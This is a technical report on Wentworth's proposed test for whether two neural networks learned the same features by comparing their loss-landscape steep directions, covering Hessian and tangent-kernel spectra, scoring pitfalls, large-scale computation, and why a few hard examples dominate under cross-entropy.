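The first block was present before training. Lin traces this to the way the network receives its inputs, which makes part of the kernel zero for any two examples that share neither number. A top pattern can therefore match a real feature without being evidence that the network learned anything. The second block is better evidence of learning, because its overlap started small and grew fastest around the time the network began to answer unseen sums correctly.

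Lin also trained a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on the same task. It uses only a few frequencies, and which ones depends on the random seed. The run that Lin describes in detail used two, and the top patterns of individual layers matched the waves at those frequencies with scores of 3.86 to 3.97 out of 4. Lin did not compare one network with another, but the result suggests a good control for Wentworth's test. Two such transformers can both add correctly while using different frequencies, and a useful comparison should detect that difference.

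When a block's eigenvalues are nearly equal, any rotation of their eigenvectors fits almost equally well, so a single eigenvector may be an arbitrary mixture. Lin compared whole blocks for this task, and a version of Wentworth's test would probably need to do the same.

The last experiment used Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, and 1,024 short passages from children's stories. Lin took the top 25 patterns for one set of parameters in each layer, measured how well the best of them detected grammatical features of the model's next word, and compared the results with those from the 25 directions along which the model's activations varied most. The kernel's patterns did better on 13 of 14 features, though often only slightly. For nouns, the scores were 0.994 and 0.964, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin notes that all these results are correlations. No one has shown that changing the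 parameters along such a direction changes the model's use of the feature.

Large eigenvalues may also reflect what is easy to learn. According to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues much faster than others, and the top ones can be shortcuts, such as a background colour that happens to correlate with the right answer. *Dissecting Hessian* (2020) reports that the steepest directions within a layer overlap strongly between different models. This overlap seems promising for comparing networks, but Lin's first block is a reason to check how much of it exists before training.

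A network's features don't have to be orthogonal, unlike eigenvectors. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) instead look for simple directions in parameter space, chosen so that a subset of them can reconstruct each sample's gradient.

### Why ridges exist

Hebbar explains ridges by counting constraints. For a network with one output, the parameter settings that give a particular answer on one training example form a surface with one dimension fewer than the parameter space. A setting that fits all k examples must lie on k such surfaces, so with N parameters, the ridge of these settings usually has at least N − k dimensions.

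It can have more if the rows of J are linearly dependent, because then some examples add no new constraint. Hebbar argues that this usually happens when a network discards information. Suppose two inputs produce identical activations at some layer, for example because a neuron replaces both −1 and −2 with zero. The later layers cannot distinguish the two inputs, so both inputs have the same gradient for every later parameter.

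Becker-Kahn questioned whether dependent rows always indicate lost information, and Hebbar asked what else could plausibly cause them. The network abx, with parameters a and b, provides a small example. At a = b = 1, its gradients for the inputs 1 and 2 are (1, 1) and (2, 2), which are parallel, yet its outputs for those inputs are different (1 and 2).

Hebbar's own experiments gave the theory little support. In networks with about 20 parameters and 4 training examples, the dimension of the ridge did not seem to predict which solution training would find. Hebbar later wrote that the precise form of the claim was probably not relevant to practical networks. The counting argument is still correct, but it guarantees a ridge only when the network has more parameters than it has outputs across the whole training set, which for MNIST means more than 600,000 parameters.

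In a research sprint that Wentworth supervised in 2022, one team tried to follow a ridge in a real network. They trained two copies of PreResNet20, an image classifier with about 270,000 parameters, and joined them by a curve of low loss, using a method from Garipov and colleagues. The gradient of the loss was close to zero along the curve, as expected. The curvature along it was smaller than in the other directions they tried but not zero, which the team thought might be due to noise. They ran out of memory before they could compute J, so they did not find out whether the ridge has the same number of dimensions along its whole length.

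Garipov and colleagues had found that networks from such a curve predict better together than any one of them alone, so the networks must differ on new inputs even though they fit the training data about equally well. A reader of the sprint's report pointed out that two perfect solutions need not share a ridge. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both satisfy ab = 1, but no continuous path of solutions connects them.

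### Minima that second derivatives cannot describe

The loss can rise along a direction that is flat in the Hessian, so such a direction is not always a ridge. For example, w⁴ and w⁶ both have a second derivative of zero at w = 0 but rise on either side. A commenter on the forum post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* used this example to argue that the Hessian is the wrong tool for neural networks. The argument comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models whose minima are degenerate, meaning the curvature is zero in some directions.

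A loss of w² stays below one millionth up to a distance of 0.001 from its minimum, compared with 0.032 for w⁴ and 0.1 for w⁶. Singular learning theory measures the breadth of a minimum with a learning coefficient, which is 1/2 for w², 1/4 for w⁴ and 1/6 for w⁶.

Such minima occur even in abx. If the correct answer is 0 for the input 1, the loss is ½a²b², and training could end at a = b = 0. There J and every entry of the Hessian are zero. The loss is zero only where a or b is zero, so the solutions form two crossing lines instead of the plane that the Hessian suggests.

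Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, considers degeneracy informative. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), he grants that the freedom to rescale weights would be a rather boring technicality by itself. He finds it more interesting that different regions of parameter space have different kinds of degeneracy, which reflect different ways of modelling the data.

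For Wentworth's test, this objection is more serious for the flat directions than for the steep ones, whose curvature is clearly positive. The pseudo-inverse removes every direction of zero curvature, whether the loss along it forms a real ridge or has a minimum like that of w⁴. The test could therefore miss anything a network has learned that affects its outputs only through higher derivatives.

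### How many steep directions real networks have

Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, found that most eigenvalues of a trained network's loss Hessian lie in a bulk near zero, with a few outliers far from it. Other researchers have since found the same in many architectures. Arjevani notes that the bulk persists even when training examples far outnumber parameters, so having more parameters than examples cannot fully explain it.

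In classifiers, the number of outliers tends to follow the number of classes. *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* traces them to the average gradient of each class. Arjevani derives a similar count by comparing a trained network with a nearby, more symmetric one. For data in 15 clusters, the symmetric network has an eigenvalue that occurs 14 times, which splits into 14 separate outliers in the trained network. The outliers of an MNIST classifier are organised in the same way.

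This could be a problem for Wentworth's test if the steepest directions of a digit classifier's loss mainly separate the ten digits. A match along those directions would then show that both networks learned the labels, which is already clear from their accuracy. Finer features, such as loops or slanted strokes, would have to appear in directions with smaller eigenvalues.

Architecture may also contribute to the outliers. In the simplified model of *Depth, Not Data* (2026), each of the largest eigenvalues is a sum of one term per layer, while each nonzero eigenvalue in the bulk is a single such term. The gap between them therefore grows with the number of layers.

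It isn't obvious where the steep directions end. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) found fewer than ten dominant eigenvalues in the tangent kernel of a network trained on materials data. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) shows that the eigenvalues of a Gauss–Newton matrix fall off exponentially. But *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the eigenvalues of well-trained image classifiers and language models follow a power law, which has no natural cut-off. With a power law, anyone running the test would have to choose how many directions to compare, and should check that the result doesn't depend on the choice.

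Language models also have outliers, but these models are further from the perfect fit that H = JᵀJ requires. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) estimated the Hessian eigenvalues of models with up to 120 billion parameters. In the small model Pythia-160M, clear outliers appeared when the numerical step size was between 0.0001 and 0.001, but not when it was much smaller or larger. Using 30 times as much data made little difference to the eigenvalues.

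Granziol and Juarev found large negative eigenvalues on a sample of text in the largest model, which OpenAI released. The model was therefore not at a minimum for that text. The negative eigenvalues cannot come from JᵀJ alone, because a sum of squares is never negative. Granziol and Juarev call the result only indicative, since they did not know what data OpenAI had used for training.

They also tested the common shortcut of treating each layer's curvature separately. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the shortcut's error averaged 94 percent of the quantity they were estimating. Steep directions in language models therefore probably involve many layers at once, and layer-by-layer calculations like those Lin used for Gemma may miss them.

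## Carrying a direction from one network to another

For two networks trained to zero error with squared loss, Wentworth's protocol reduces to a few lines of linear algebra. The algebra shows when the match should be perfect, which Wentworth's post doesn't cover. It also shows that the most obvious score can be close to zero even when the two networks nearly agree. The algebra and worked examples are original to this report unless credited to a source.

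### The algorithm

Call the networks A and B, with parameter Jacobians J_A and J_B and input gradients G_A and G_B.

1. Take a steep direction v of A, of length 1. A parameter step along v changes A's outputs on the training data by J_A v = σu, where u is the pattern over examples that belongs to v and σ is its singular value.
2. Find the smallest data change dx that satisfies G_A dx = −J_A v.
3. Compute B's parameter response to the same data change, dθ_B = −J_B⁺ G_B dx.
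4. Score how closely dθ_B follows B's own steep directions.

In step 2, the shift along v cancels the change that the altered inputs make to A's outputs, so A's smallest response to dx is exactly v. In step 3, the pseudo-inverse J_B⁺ gives the smallest parameter shift that cancels the output change G_B dx as closely as B's parameters allow. Every step is linear, so making v a thousand times shorter to keep the changes small also makes dx and dθ_B a thousand times shorter and doesn't change the score.

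Step 2 has many solutions because images have many more pixels than the network has outputs. The network's output on an MNIST image depends only on that image's 784 pixels, so the equation splits into 60,000 separate problems, one per image. For a digit classifier with ten outputs, each problem has ten equations and 784 unknowns. The pixels can therefore change in at least 774 independent directions without affecting A's outputs to first order, and adding any such change to a solution gives another solution.

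Suppose network A has a single output. Let g be the gradient of that output with respect to the pixels of one image, and let c be the required change in that output. The smallest solution is the pixel change cg/|g|², which moves the image along g. The less A's output depends on the pixels, the larger this change has to be. If g is zero and c is not, there is no solution.

Input changes that have the same effect on A's output can have very different effects on B's. Suppose every training image consists of two equal pixels, A's output is x₁ + x₂, and B's is 2x₁, so the networks agree on all the training data. One can raise A's output by 0.02 by raising x₁ by 0.02, by raising x₂ by 0.02, or by raising both by 0.01. B's output then rises by 0.04, 0 or 0.02, respectively. The smallest of these changes is to raise both pixels, which has the same effect on both networks. But the test is not symmetric.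 The smallest change that raises B's output by 0.02 is to raise x₁ alone by 0.01, and this raises A's output by only 0.01.

Choosing the smallest dx therefore assumes that equal changes to any two pixels count equally, and that pixel changes with no effect on A should be left out. The natural abstraction hypothesis implies neither assumption. Rescaling some of the pixels would give a different dx and possibly a different result, so it seems sensible to run the test in both directions and with more than one solution of step 2.

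### When the match is perfect

Suppose the two networks' input gradients agree, so that G_A = G_B. (Whether they do in practice is a separate question.) The data change then alters B's outputs exactly as it alters A's, by −σu, and B's response is

dθ_B = σ J_B⁺ u

For a perfect match, this must lie along a steep direction w of B. Write q for the pattern that belongs to w and s for its singular value, so that J_B w = sq. Now multiply dθ_B by J_B. If B has enough parameters to adjust each output independently, J_B J_B⁺ changes nothing and the result is σu. But if dθ_B is a multiple of w, the result must also be a multiple of q. Since u and q both have length 1, they must be equal, apart from a possible change of sign. The argument also works in reverse, because J_B⁺ q = w/s. As q is an eigenvector of B's tangent kernel, the condition for a perfect match is

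J_B J_Bᵀ u = s² u

The pattern u, which is an eigenvector of A's tangent kernel, must also be an eigenvector of B's. Its eigenvalue there, s², must be large too, or w would not be steep. For all of A's steep directions to carry over perfectly, each of their patterns must meet both conditions. The eigenvalues can differ between the networks.

The toy networks abx and pqrx meet the condition because they share the pattern (1, 2) and both outputs rise one for one with the input.

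The result depends on A's parameters only through u. If the input gradients agree, one could therefore compare the eigenvectors of the two tangent kernels directly, without the data change. The data change adds information only to the extent that the input gradients differ.

### Why the plain cosine misleads

The cosine of the angle between dθ_B and B's steep direction w is 1 when they line up and 0 when they are perpendicular, but small output errors can distort this score. J_B⁺ divides each component of the output change by the corresponding singular value. Along a shallow direction, B's outputs barely respond to its parameters, so correcting even a small output error takes a large parameter shift.

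Suppose B has two directions, with singular values 3 and 0.1, its patterns are rotated by 10° from A's, and the input gradients agree. A's steep pattern u has a component of 0.985 along B's steep pattern and 0.174 along its shallow one. Dividing by the singular values gives a shift dθ_B of 0.985/3 = 0.33 along B's steep direction and 0.174/0.1 = 1.74 along its shallow direction. The cosine between dθ_B and the steep direction is about 0.19, so the networks look almost unrelated even though their patterns are 10° apart.

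Multiplying dθ_B by J_B before taking the cosine fixes this. The components go back to 0.985 and 0.174, and the cosine with B's steep pattern is about 0.98. The table gives both scores for other rotations.

| Rotation between the patterns | Plain cosine | Cosine after multiplying by J_B |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1° | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 2° | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 10° | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| 30° | 0.06 | 0.87 |

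The problem is probably worse in real networks. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) measured the curvature of a 150-million-parameter language model and resolved eigenvalues spanning six orders of magnitude. Over that range, the largest singular value is 1,000 times the smallest, so a rotation of 0.06° towards the shallowest pattern would lower the plain cosine to 0.7. A low plain cosine is therefore very weak evidence that two networks have learned different things.

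Damping raises the plain cosine, but how much depends on the tester's choice of λ. In the 10° example, λ = 0.01 raises it from 0.19 to 0.35, and λ = 1 raises it to more than 0.99. The result of a hard cut-off also depends on where the tester sets it. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) used a pseudo-inverse that ignores eigenvalues of 0.0001 or less, and acknowledged that they had not tested other values. B's eigenvalues are 9 and 0.01, so any cut-off between the two would remove the shallow direction and raise the cosine to 1.

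### Scores a tester could report

There are at least three reasonable scores:

- Cosine with one eigenvector: |w·dθ_B| / |dθ_B|, where w is one of B's steep directions.
- Overlap with the top-k subspace: the share of the squared length of dθ_B that lies in the space spanned by B's k steepest directions. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) uses the same kind of measure to find how much of a network's gradient lies in its steepest directions during training.
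- Curvature-weighted overlap: |q·J_B dθ_B| / |J_B dθ_B|, where q is the pattern that belongs to w. To cover k directions, take the share of the squared length of J_B dθ_B that lies in the top k patterns.

If B moved by dθ_B while the data stayed the same, its loss would rise by ½|J_B dθ_B|². The square of the curvature-weighted overlap is the share of this rise that comes from the steep direction. In the 10° example, that share is 97 percent, although the steep direction accounts for only 3 percent of the squared length of dθ_B.

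This score also takes the least computation. When B can adjust each output independently, J_B dθ_B equals −G_B dx, so we don't need to find dθ_B. But multiplying any vector by J_B favours steep directions, and in the 10° example a random parameter step would usually score above 0.99. Any baseline for this score should therefore start from random data changes rather than random parameter steps.

The top-k overlap depends heavily on k. A random direction in a space of d dimensions has an average overlap of k/d, so the overlap rises with k even by chance. The division by singular values also affects it. In the 10° example, the overlap is 0.03 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2.

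*Dissecting Hessian* uses a related measure to compare two whole subspaces: the average squared cosine of the angles between them. It applies this measure to networks of the same architecture, one layer at a time. The researchers trained five copies of each of several image classifiers from different random starts. The overlap between the copies' subspaces peaked when the subspace dimension, k, was close to the layer's number of outputs.

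They attribute the peak mainly to similarities between the copies' average inputs, not to learned features. In many layers, each of the steepest directions is roughly a combination of output neurons paired with the layer's average input. The combinations differ between copies, but once k reaches the number of outputs, they span the whole output space in both. The comparison then reduces to the squared cosine between the two average inputs. These inputs are identical in the first layer, and in later layers they contain no negative numbers, so they tend to point in similar directions. A tester who reported only the best k could easily mistake this for a match in learned features. The effect was weaker in networks with batch normalisation, which shifts activations so that their average is zero.

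### When single eigenvectors are meaningless

As in Lin's blocks, a single eigenvector can be an arbitrary mixture when eigenvalues are close together. How far a small error can turn an eigenvector depends on the gap between the eigenvalues. If a diagonal matrix has eigenvalues 5.01 and 5, an error of 0.01 in the off-diagonal entries turns its eigenvectors by 32°. If the eigenvalues are 5 and 1, the same error turns them by only 0.14°.

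*A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) proves that the sine of the angle between the true and estimated eigenvectors is at most twice the size of the error, divided by the gap to the nearest other eigenvalue. If the gap is less than twice the error, the bound allows any angle, and a cosine with that single eigenvector may be meaningless. The paper also proves a similar bound for the singular vectors of non-square matrices, which covers both the steep directions and the patterns of J.

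The "error" can be the difference between the two networks' tangent kernels, as well as the result of rounding or of using a sample of the data. Two nearly identical kernels could still have quite different individual eigenvectors wherever several eigenvalues are close together.

Comparing whole subspaces avoids much of this. Tran and Vu (2025) point out in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* that the space spanned by the top k eigenvectors is well defined whenever the kth eigenvalue is larger than the next one, even if some of the top k are equal. A tester should therefore choose k so that there is a clear gap between those two eigenvalues.

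The classical bound guarantees an error below 0.01 in the subspace only if the gap between eigenvalues is at least about 157 times the size of the error in the matrix. Tran and Vu prove a bound that works with much smaller gaps if the error in the matrix is not strongly related to the leading eigenvectors. This condition seems reasonable for sampling noise but less so for the difference between two trained networks, which could well be concentrated in the steepest directions.

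### Computing the steep directions at scale

In a small version of the test, one can compute everything exactly. With 1,000 training images and ten outputs, the tangent kernel has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. It takes up about 400 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can find all its eigenvectors. The steep direction for each pattern u is then Jᵀu/σ.

This becomes impossible for large networks. With m parameters, H contains on the order of m² numbers and takes on the order of m³ operations to invert, as *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) notes. Storing H for ResNet-50, which has about 23 million parameters, would take about 2,100 terabytes at four bytes per number.

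Researchers therefore use methods that need only the product of H with a vector v. One way to compute it is to take the gradient of the loss, form its dot product with v, and differentiate the result (*Hessian Surgery*, 2026). This takes two backward passes through the network and about as much memory as a gradient. For ResNet-50 and 128 images, one product took about 5 seconds on an Apple processor without a graphics card.

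Granziol and Juarev instead computed the gradient at two points, one a small step forward along v and one a small step back, and divided the difference between the gradients by the distance between the points. A step that is too long brings in higher derivatives, and one that is too short amplifies rounding errors, so they saw clear outliers only for a limited range of step sizes. Their method also splits the model across many processors. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, one product took 12.4 seconds on one graphics processor and 2.2 seconds on eight. For a model with 32 billion parameters and a smaller batch of text, it took 9.4 seconds on eight.

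The Lanczos algorithm turns these products into eigenvectors:

1. Start with a random vector of length 1.
2. Multiply the latest vector by H.
3. Subtract from the result its components along all the earlier vectors, and rescale what remains to length 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are m vectors.
5. Use the numbers from these steps to form a small m × m matrix. Its largest eigenvalues approximate those of H, and its eigenvectors give the recipe for combining the m vectors into approximate eigenvectors of H.

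Nearly all the time goes into the products with H. Granziol and Juarev found that the rest of the algorithm added less than 2 percent. If only the largest eigenvalue is needed, a short run may be enough. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) uses 100 steps for language models and reports stable estimates from about 500 training samples. At 5 seconds per product, 100 steps for ResNet-50 would take a little over eight minutes.

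A longer run finds more directions but needs much more memory, because it stores every vector. Meterez and colleagues took 1,200 steps, and the vectors for a single checkpoint filled about 750 gigabytes across 16 H100 processors. Without the full subtraction in step 3, rounding errors spoiled the results after about 100 steps. Meterez and colleagues also lost accuracy when they stored the vectors as 16-bit numbers. Granziol and Juarev used a different 16-bit format and saw minimal changes. The length of the runs may explain part of this difference, since Meterez and colleagues describe the earlier runs as only 10 to 20 steps long.

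Even 1,200 steps may not be enough for a language model, because m steps give at most m eigenvectors. In models that Meterez and colleagues trained with small or medium batches, the number of large eigenvalues was close to the vocabulary size of 8,192 tokens. Most of the corresponding directions lay in the final layer, which turns activations into a score for each possible next token. The steepest directions of language models may therefore mainly separate one output token from another, much as those of a digit classifier seem to separate the digits.

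In language models, H differs from the Gauss–Newton matrix, but Meterez and colleagues found that the two matrices' largest eigenvalues agreed. They also used the Gauss–Newton matrix from 90 percent of the way through training to build a quadratic approximation to the loss. Training on this approximation predicted the decrease in the real loss to within 10 percent for most of the remaining training. The local approximation that the test relies on therefore seems fairly accurate late in training, even for a model that does not fit its data perfectly.

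### Computing the response at scale

The data change takes relatively little computation because step 2 splits into one small problem per image. The plain cosine and the top-k overlap also require dθ_B, which means solving a very large system of equations. The conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver, does this using only products Hv. *Influence Functions and the Hessian Estimation*, a tutorial, compares it with other methods on a simple digit classifier with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images. Conjugate gradient and direct inversion both predicted the effect of removing training images almost perfectly. A method that samples one image at a time gave noisier predictions, and ignoring the off-diagonal entries of H gave much worse ones. This classifier had regularisation and a single minimum, so its equations were easier to solve than those of a network on a ridge, where very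 small eigenvalues slow the solver down.

For large models, researchers more often use Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC. It ignores the curvature that links different layers and approximates each layer's block of H by combining two small matrices. One contains the average product of each pair of the layer's input activations, and the other contains the same averages for the loss gradients at the layer's outputs (*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, 2026). For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion numbers with two million.

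K-FAC treats a layer's inputs as independent of the gradients at its outputs, though they usually aren't. An improved version, EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but remeasures the curvature along each one. Sindlinger and colleagues note that this correction requires another pass over the training data. According to *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025), EK-FAC takes up about 3 to 5.25 times as much storage as the weights, depending on the layer's shape. Most of the computation is done only once, so carrying many directions across does not take much more computation than carrying one.

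Hong and colleagues measured the error these shortcuts introduce, using small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits. More accurate approximations of H generally gave better predictions of the effect of removing some training examples. In an eight-layer network trained for 1,000 passes through the data, replacing H with the Gauss–Newton matrix caused only 0.04 percent of the total approximation error. Ignoring links between layers caused 8 percent, and the Kronecker form caused the remaining 92 percent. EK-FAC removed much of the error from the Kronecker form, but its eigenvectors were further from the true ones in deeper networks.

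This limitation is serious because the test compares directions. *Dissecting Hessian* found that a Kronecker approximation reproduced the top eigenvectors reasonably well in a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons. But in a 1.3-billion-parameter model that Granziol and Juarev fine-tuned on code, products with H computed without the links between layers had an average cosine of only 0.004 with the true products. Kronecker factors could also create false matches, because they force the eigenvectors of both networks into the same restricted form.

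It therefore seems safer to find the steep directions with exact products and the Lanczos algorithm, and to use Kronecker factors only to speed up the solution for dθ_B. Hong and colleagues describe a recent method, ASTRA, that similarly uses EK-FAC to guide an iterative solver. The solver needs fewer steps as a result, and its influence estimates are more accurate than those from EK-FAC alone.

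## Why a few hard examples dominated the first trial

Wentworth tried the test on a simple MNIST classifier and reported in a comment under the original post that a handful of misclassified or barely correct images dominated all the effects. The phenomenon he had predicted "just wasn't super relevant". He described the trial in two sentences, without numbers or code, and didn't say which loss he used, how many networks he trained or how he scored a match. His report is therefore weak evidence on whether different networks learn the same things, but it is better evidence that the test, run in the obvious way, mostly measures the influence of a few hard images.

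No one seems to have published a replication. The closest later work is *Contrast transfer functions help quantify neural network out-of-distribution generalization in HRTEM* (2025), which studies networks that segment electron microscope images. It compares the steepest directions of the loss on different datasets and reports that they tend to align during training when the networks generalise well from one dataset to the other. But it doesn't carry a data change from one network to another, so it doesn't test Wentworth's prediction.

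Wentworth didn't explain why the hard images dominated. The explanation below is an inference from the formulas, on the assumption that he used the usual cross-entropy loss. The example numbers are made up.

### How cross-entropy weights each example

For a classifier with two classes and a single score, the loss on an example is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, give the second derivative of this loss with respect to the score as p(1 − p). This is the example's curvature weight, which multiplies its output gradients in the Hessian. The first derivative has size 1 − p, the example's error, and multiplies the second derivatives of the output in the part of the Hessian that vanishes at a perfect fit.

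| Probability of the correct class, p | Curvature weight, p(1 − p) | Error, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

An image at p = 0.5 has 250 times the curvature weight of one at p = 0.999, so if their output gradients are the same, one hard image curves the loss as much as 250 easy ones. With ten classes the weight becomes a matrix, but its entries also shrink towards zero as the network becomes certain.

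A handful of MNIST's 60,000 training images can dominate only if the network classifies the rest with very high confidence. Ten images at p = 0.5 would hold about 4 percent of the total curvature weight if the others were all at p = 0.999, and 81 percent if they were at p = 0.99999. The length and direction of the gradients also matter, so easy images can still produce a steep direction if thousands of their gradients point the same way.

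An image that the network confidently misclassifies has little curvature weight, but its large error contributes to the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂θ∂x, which relates a change in the data to a parameter response. In a network with one parameter and output θx, an example's mixed derivative is p(1 − p)θx − (1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. This is about −1.04 at p = 0.01 and 0.006 at p = 0.999, so the same small change to the input changes the loss gradient about 175 times as much for the misclassified example.

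The error terms probably matter less in the Hessian, because Cohen and colleagues found that leaving them out barely changed its largest eigenvalue. Images that were only just classified correctly therefore probably had their effect mainly through the Hessian, and images that were confidently misclassified had theirs mainly through the mixed derivative.

### What this does to the comparison

Suppose network A has two training images whose output gradients are perpendicular and equally long, with p = 0.5 on the first image and 0.999 on the second. Ignoring the error terms, A's steepest direction is the first image's output gradient. A step along it changes only the output on the first image, so the data change alters only that image. Network B responds along its own output gradient for the same image. If B also has p = 0.5 on that image, this is B's steepest direction and the networks match.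 If B is instead sure of the first image and unsure of the second, the response follows B's shallow direction and they don't match. The result mostly shows whether the same images are hard for both networks.

The curvature weights affect the steep directions more than the response. If a network with one output can adjust that output independently on each example, and the error terms are negligible, the weights cancel from both sides of the formula for dθ. A simple MNIST classifier may have too few parameters to do this, in which case its response has to be a compromise between examples. If a hard image at p = 0.5 requires a shift of 1 in some parameter and an equally sensitive easy image at p = 0.999 requires −1, the formula gives 0.992, almost exactly the shift the hard image requires.

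Hard images can be informative, though. In *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary*, Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues (2023) computed exact Hessians for networks with about 100,000 parameters, trained on small datasets that included a subset of MNIST. On their two-dimensional datasets, the loss gradients of inputs near the decision boundary, where the network switches from one class to another, lined up almost perfectly with the steepest directions. In one three-class dataset, the steepest direction corresponded to the boundary between one pair of classes and the second steepest to the boundary between another pair. Where a network puts the boundary between 1s and 7s is part of what it has learned, so a match on such directions would provide some information about what two networks have in common, but little about the strokes and loops they use on ordinary digits.

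### Why more training would not have solved this

Wentworth's protocol requires zero loss, which cross-entropy doesn't reach at any finite parameters. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* for linear classifiers on data they can separate perfectly. In this setting, gradient descent keeps increasing the weights, whose size eventually grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the examples closest to the decision boundary come to dominate the gradient.

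A similar thing can happen in a deep network. Once it classifies every training image correctly, doubling the weights and biases of the last layer doubles all the scores and lowers the loss further. Suppose one image has a score of 2 and another a score of 6. Their curvature weights are 0.105 and 0.0025, a ratio of about 43. After doubling, the scores are 4 and 12, and the ratio is about 2,900. Further training that scales up the scores in this way shrinks every curvature weight, but the hardest images account for a growing share of the total.

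Wentworth's network was even further from the protocol's assumption because it misclassified some of its training images, which means it hadn't fit its data under any of the usual losses.

The outcome may also depend on when training stops. Cohen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and found that the Hessian's largest eigenvalue fell near the end of training, as the curvature weights shrank. The largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ, which leaves out those weights, kept rising. Two networks that stop at different levels of confidence could therefore have different steep directions even if their output gradients are the same.

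### Reweighting the examples

A reader who replied to Wentworth had expected the method to put a lot of weight on such images, and suggested reweighting the data towards a better distribution. The reader thought there should be mathematically natural ways to do this but didn't name one. Wentworth answered that something like this might work, but he hadn't spent much time on it before moving on to an experiment with generative networks.

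A natural choice is to divide each example's loss by its curvature weight, p(1 − p), held fixed at its current value. This gives every example a curvature weight of 1, but it also changes the error from 1 − p to 1/p, which is 100 for an image at p = 0.01. In the θx example, the wrong image's mixed derivative falls from 175 times the easy one's to about 18 times, which is a large improvement but still not equal. The trained parameters would also no longer minimize the reweighted loss, so the formula for the response would not strictly apply without more training. That training would change every p, and therefore the weights.

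Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) addressed a closely related problem in *RelatIF*. They trained a logistic regression model on MNIST and used influence functions to find the most influential training image for each of 10,000 test images. Only 2,704 different images came up, and the model gave them an average probability of 0.168, so the same misclassified or doubtful images were selected repeatedly. When they divided each image's influence by the size of the parameter change that reweighting it would cause, they got 8,582 different images with an average probability of 0.929.

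For each of 100 test images, the model was retrained without the training image that had the highest ordinary influence. On average, this changed the loss on the test image by 0.0106 and moved the parameters by 0.039. Removing the image with the highest relative influence instead changed the loss by 0.0084 and moved the parameters by 0.004. The division therefore kept most of the effect on the loss while moving the parameters about a tenth as far.

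A similar correction to Wentworth's test could divide each image's contribution to dθ by its length. The test would then compare only the directions in which images move the two networks' parameters, not how far they move them. This would limit the effect of a few bad images but also discard real differences in how much each network depends on particular images. Barshan and colleagues removed images rather than altering them, so their figures only suggest that such a correction could work here.

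### Squared loss

Training with squared loss would follow the proposal more closely, because it gives every example a curvature weight of 1 and can reach zero at finite parameters. The test would then measure which patterns of output over the whole training set, the top eigenvectors of the tangent kernel, each network's parameters can change most easily. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019), in *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training*, show that in very wide networks trained with cross-entropy, the steep directions correspond to a weighted version of these patterns, in which images near the decision boundary count most. (The paper prints the largest weight as 1/3, apparently a slip for 1/4.)

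Equal curvature weights don't guarantee equal influence, because images with larger output gradients still affect the result more. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a network with two hidden layers to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They mislabelled 50 images and made another 50 atypical by moving them far from their class average without changing their labels. They then measured how strongly each group's gradient pointed along the steepest direction. Under squared loss, the atypical images strongly influenced that direction. Under cross-entropy, their influence fell by orders of magnitude as the network's predictions for them became more confident, and the mislabelled images had the most influence.

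Squared loss may therefore only change which few images dominate. But Kwag and colleagues created their outliers artificially, displacing them all along the same line. When they used random directions instead, the outliers' influence fell about tenfold. They also measured this influence during training, while the network still made errors. Their measure can't be applied directly at zero loss, because each group's gradient is zero. Sabanayagam and colleagues report that the link between steep directions and the decision boundary also holds for other loss functions, which is another reason to doubt that a new loss would remove the problem completely.

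### Leaving out the loss's curvature

The simplest change is to keep training the network with cross-entropy, but use JᵀJ in place of the Hessian and drop the error terms. The test would then measure the same kind of output patterns as with squared loss, but in the kind of network people ordinarily train. However, the directions it finds would no longer be the steep directions of the training loss, so a match would be weaker evidence about which parameter changes that loss penalises.

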